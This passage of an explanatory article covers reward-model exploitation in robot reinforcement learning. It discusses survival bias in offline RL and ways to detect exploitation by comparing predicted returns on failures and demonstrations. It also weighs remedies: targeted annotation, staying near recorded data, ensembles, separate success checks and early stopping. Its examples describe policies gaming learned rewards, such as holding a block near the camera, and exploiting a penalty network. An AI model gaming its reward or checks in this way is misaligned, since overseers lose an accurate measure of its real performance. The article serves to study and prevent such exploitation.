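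A small grid world shows how the two conditions work together. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Episodes end immediately if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that has reached the key can stay there indefinitely. The pessimistic algorithm treats an episode that ends early as having the lowest possible return. Whichever of the wrong rewards it receives, it therefore learns to reach the key, where the recorded behaviour can continue longest. Behavioural cloning fails on the same data because it also copies the bad episodes.

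The same bias exists in many recordings of a simulated hopping robot, because an episode ends when the robot falls. Every episode of a simulated running robot lasts 1,000 steps, so length doesn't indicate quality. Policies trained on the running robot's recordings with wrong rewards usually did no better than the recorded behaviour or a policy cloned from it. Data from near-perfect policies was an exception, since staying close to such data is enough to perform well. The reward also mattered more when the recordings came from many different policies, because a policy could then stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad.

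Robot manipulation can have a favourable bias too. On 15 simulated manipulation tasks, Li and colleagues marked the end of each successful episode as a state that could continue indefinitely, while failures stopped at a time limit. With wrong rewards, their most pessimistic algorithms generally did at least as well as cloning. But CQL, a popular algorithm with a reputation for caution, almost always failed with wrong rewards on a simulated walking robot.

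This effect probably gave Cabi and colleagues little protection. Their episodes nearly all had the same length, their stored data was so varied that a policy could stay close to it without stacking anything, and their algorithm had no explicit correction to keep the policy near the data. The variety helped their policies a lot, but it also made the quality of the learned reward more important.

Systems that learn mainly from good demonstrations are less likely to suffer from a bad reward model. But the survival instinct can also work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that if the stored episodes consistently show unwanted behaviour, even the correct reward may not lead to the right policy.

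### Detecting exploitation on a robot

A low success rate doesn't show whether a policy exploited the reward model or just failed to learn. For example, Robometer's rewards did worse than a success reward alone on two groups of simulated tasks. The policies may have exploited errors in the rewards, or the progress estimates may have been too noisy to be useful. To tell the difference, researchers need each policy's predicted reward as well as its real success rate.

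The comparison that Tien and colleagues used would also work on a robot. A team can run the reward model on the policy's failed episodes and on successful demonstrations of the same task. If the failures have higher predicted returns, the reward model is wrong. If the demonstrations have higher predicted returns but the policy doesn't learn to match them, the problem is more likely to be in the RL algorithm or its data. The only new annotation needed is a judgement of which episodes failed.

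The Interactive Agents Team found that predicted reward rose steadily during training, by similar amounts on training and held-out episodes, and concluded that its agents weren't overfitting to particular episodes and instructions. But the same reward model scored both sets of episodes, so an agent that had learned to exploit an error in that model could have improved on both. Stronger evidence of improvement came from people, who judged the trained agents more successful than the cloned one.

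Tan and colleagues' ProgAgent learns to predict progress from videos of successful behaviour and uses a "push-back" loss to counter exploitation. While the agent practises, this loss lowers the predicted progress in the agent's own episodes and makes the predictions less certain. Without it, success dropped substantially on the last of three simulated tasks. Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to misleadingly high predictions and reward hacking, but the test compares only the agents' performance, so it doesn't establish the cause. The loss also has a drawback, which is that it applies to all the agent's episodes, including successful ones.

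In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping artificial failures physically plausible so that they don't introduce features a policy can exploit. If every setback in the training data is a reversed video, for instance, a model might learn to recognise setbacks by objects floating upwards into the gripper, and then fail to lower its prediction when a real object falls.

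The survey also warns that a better policy doesn't prove that its reward measures progress faithfully, because exploration, the policy network and the way people reset the scene affect the result too. It sorts existing benchmarks by whether they test the accuracy of progress estimates, their robustness or their usefulness for tasks such as policy training. A reward model could do well on all three and still have an error that a policy would exploit after longer training.

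### Remedies and their costs

Annotating a policy's new behaviour corrects the reward errors that the policy has exploited. Sketching 50 full-length episodes takes less than an hour, but repeating the rest of the training cycle takes longer.

The choice of episodes to annotate also matters. If 5 of 500 new episodes contain a delusion, a random sample of 50 has a 59% chance of missing all of them. Sorting the episodes by predicted return and checking the highest ones for failures would find the delusions much faster. However, this only works for mistakes the robot can safely make at least once.

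Keeping a policy close to the recorded data limits how far it can go in exploiting errors in the learned reward. The Interactive Agents Team did this by continuing to train its agents on imitation, and critic-regularised regression does it by copying only stored actions. However, the policy may also miss good behaviour that nobody has recorded.

A policy can also exploit a penalty meant to keep it close to the training data. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty on KL divergence, performance got even worse. For a language model, this divergence can be computed from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Tien and colleagues had to use another neural network to estimate how much the visited states and actions differed from the training data, and the policy exploited that network too. They suspect that other versions of the penalty could still work.

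**Ensembles** combine several reward models and rely on a prediction only if the models agree. One simple rule is to use the lowest prediction. If three models predict 0.97, 0.55 and 0.62 for the camera trick, it receives a reward of 0.55, while a real stack with predictions of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86 receives 0.86. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or other cautious adjustments reduced over-optimisation.

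Ensembles need more computation and can undervalue good behaviour that is merely unusual. They also fail when all the models make the same mistake. Three networks trained on the same camera view might predict 0.97, 0.94 and 0.95 for the trick, and even the lowest is higher than the reward for a real stack. In that case, adding a second camera would help more than adding a fourth network.

**A separate success check** gives the policy a reward that doesn't depend on the progress model. A person standing next to the robot would give no success reward for holding the block close to the camera. Combined with proper shaping, the check also prevents errors in the progress estimates from changing which policy is best. But someone has to judge every practice attempt, as in the real-robot experiments of Nie and colleagues. Replacing that person with a learned success detector saves work but gives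 the policy another network to exploit. A physical signal, such as the computer recognising a USB key, is harder to exploit.

**Stopping on human-judged performance** means testing saved versions of the policy during training and keeping one from before real success starts to fall. This limits the damage but doesn't repair the reward model. But small tests are unreliable. Detecting a fall in success from 80% to 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 80 attempts per version, or nearly half an hour at 20 seconds each, not counting the time to reset the blocks.

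Choosing the best version from small tests also creates the problem of selecting overestimates again. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 60% and each gets ten attempts, the best one will score about 83% on average. A team that reports this score will overstate how well its robot works, even though people judged every attempt correctly. The final result should come only from a fresh set of attempts by the chosen version.
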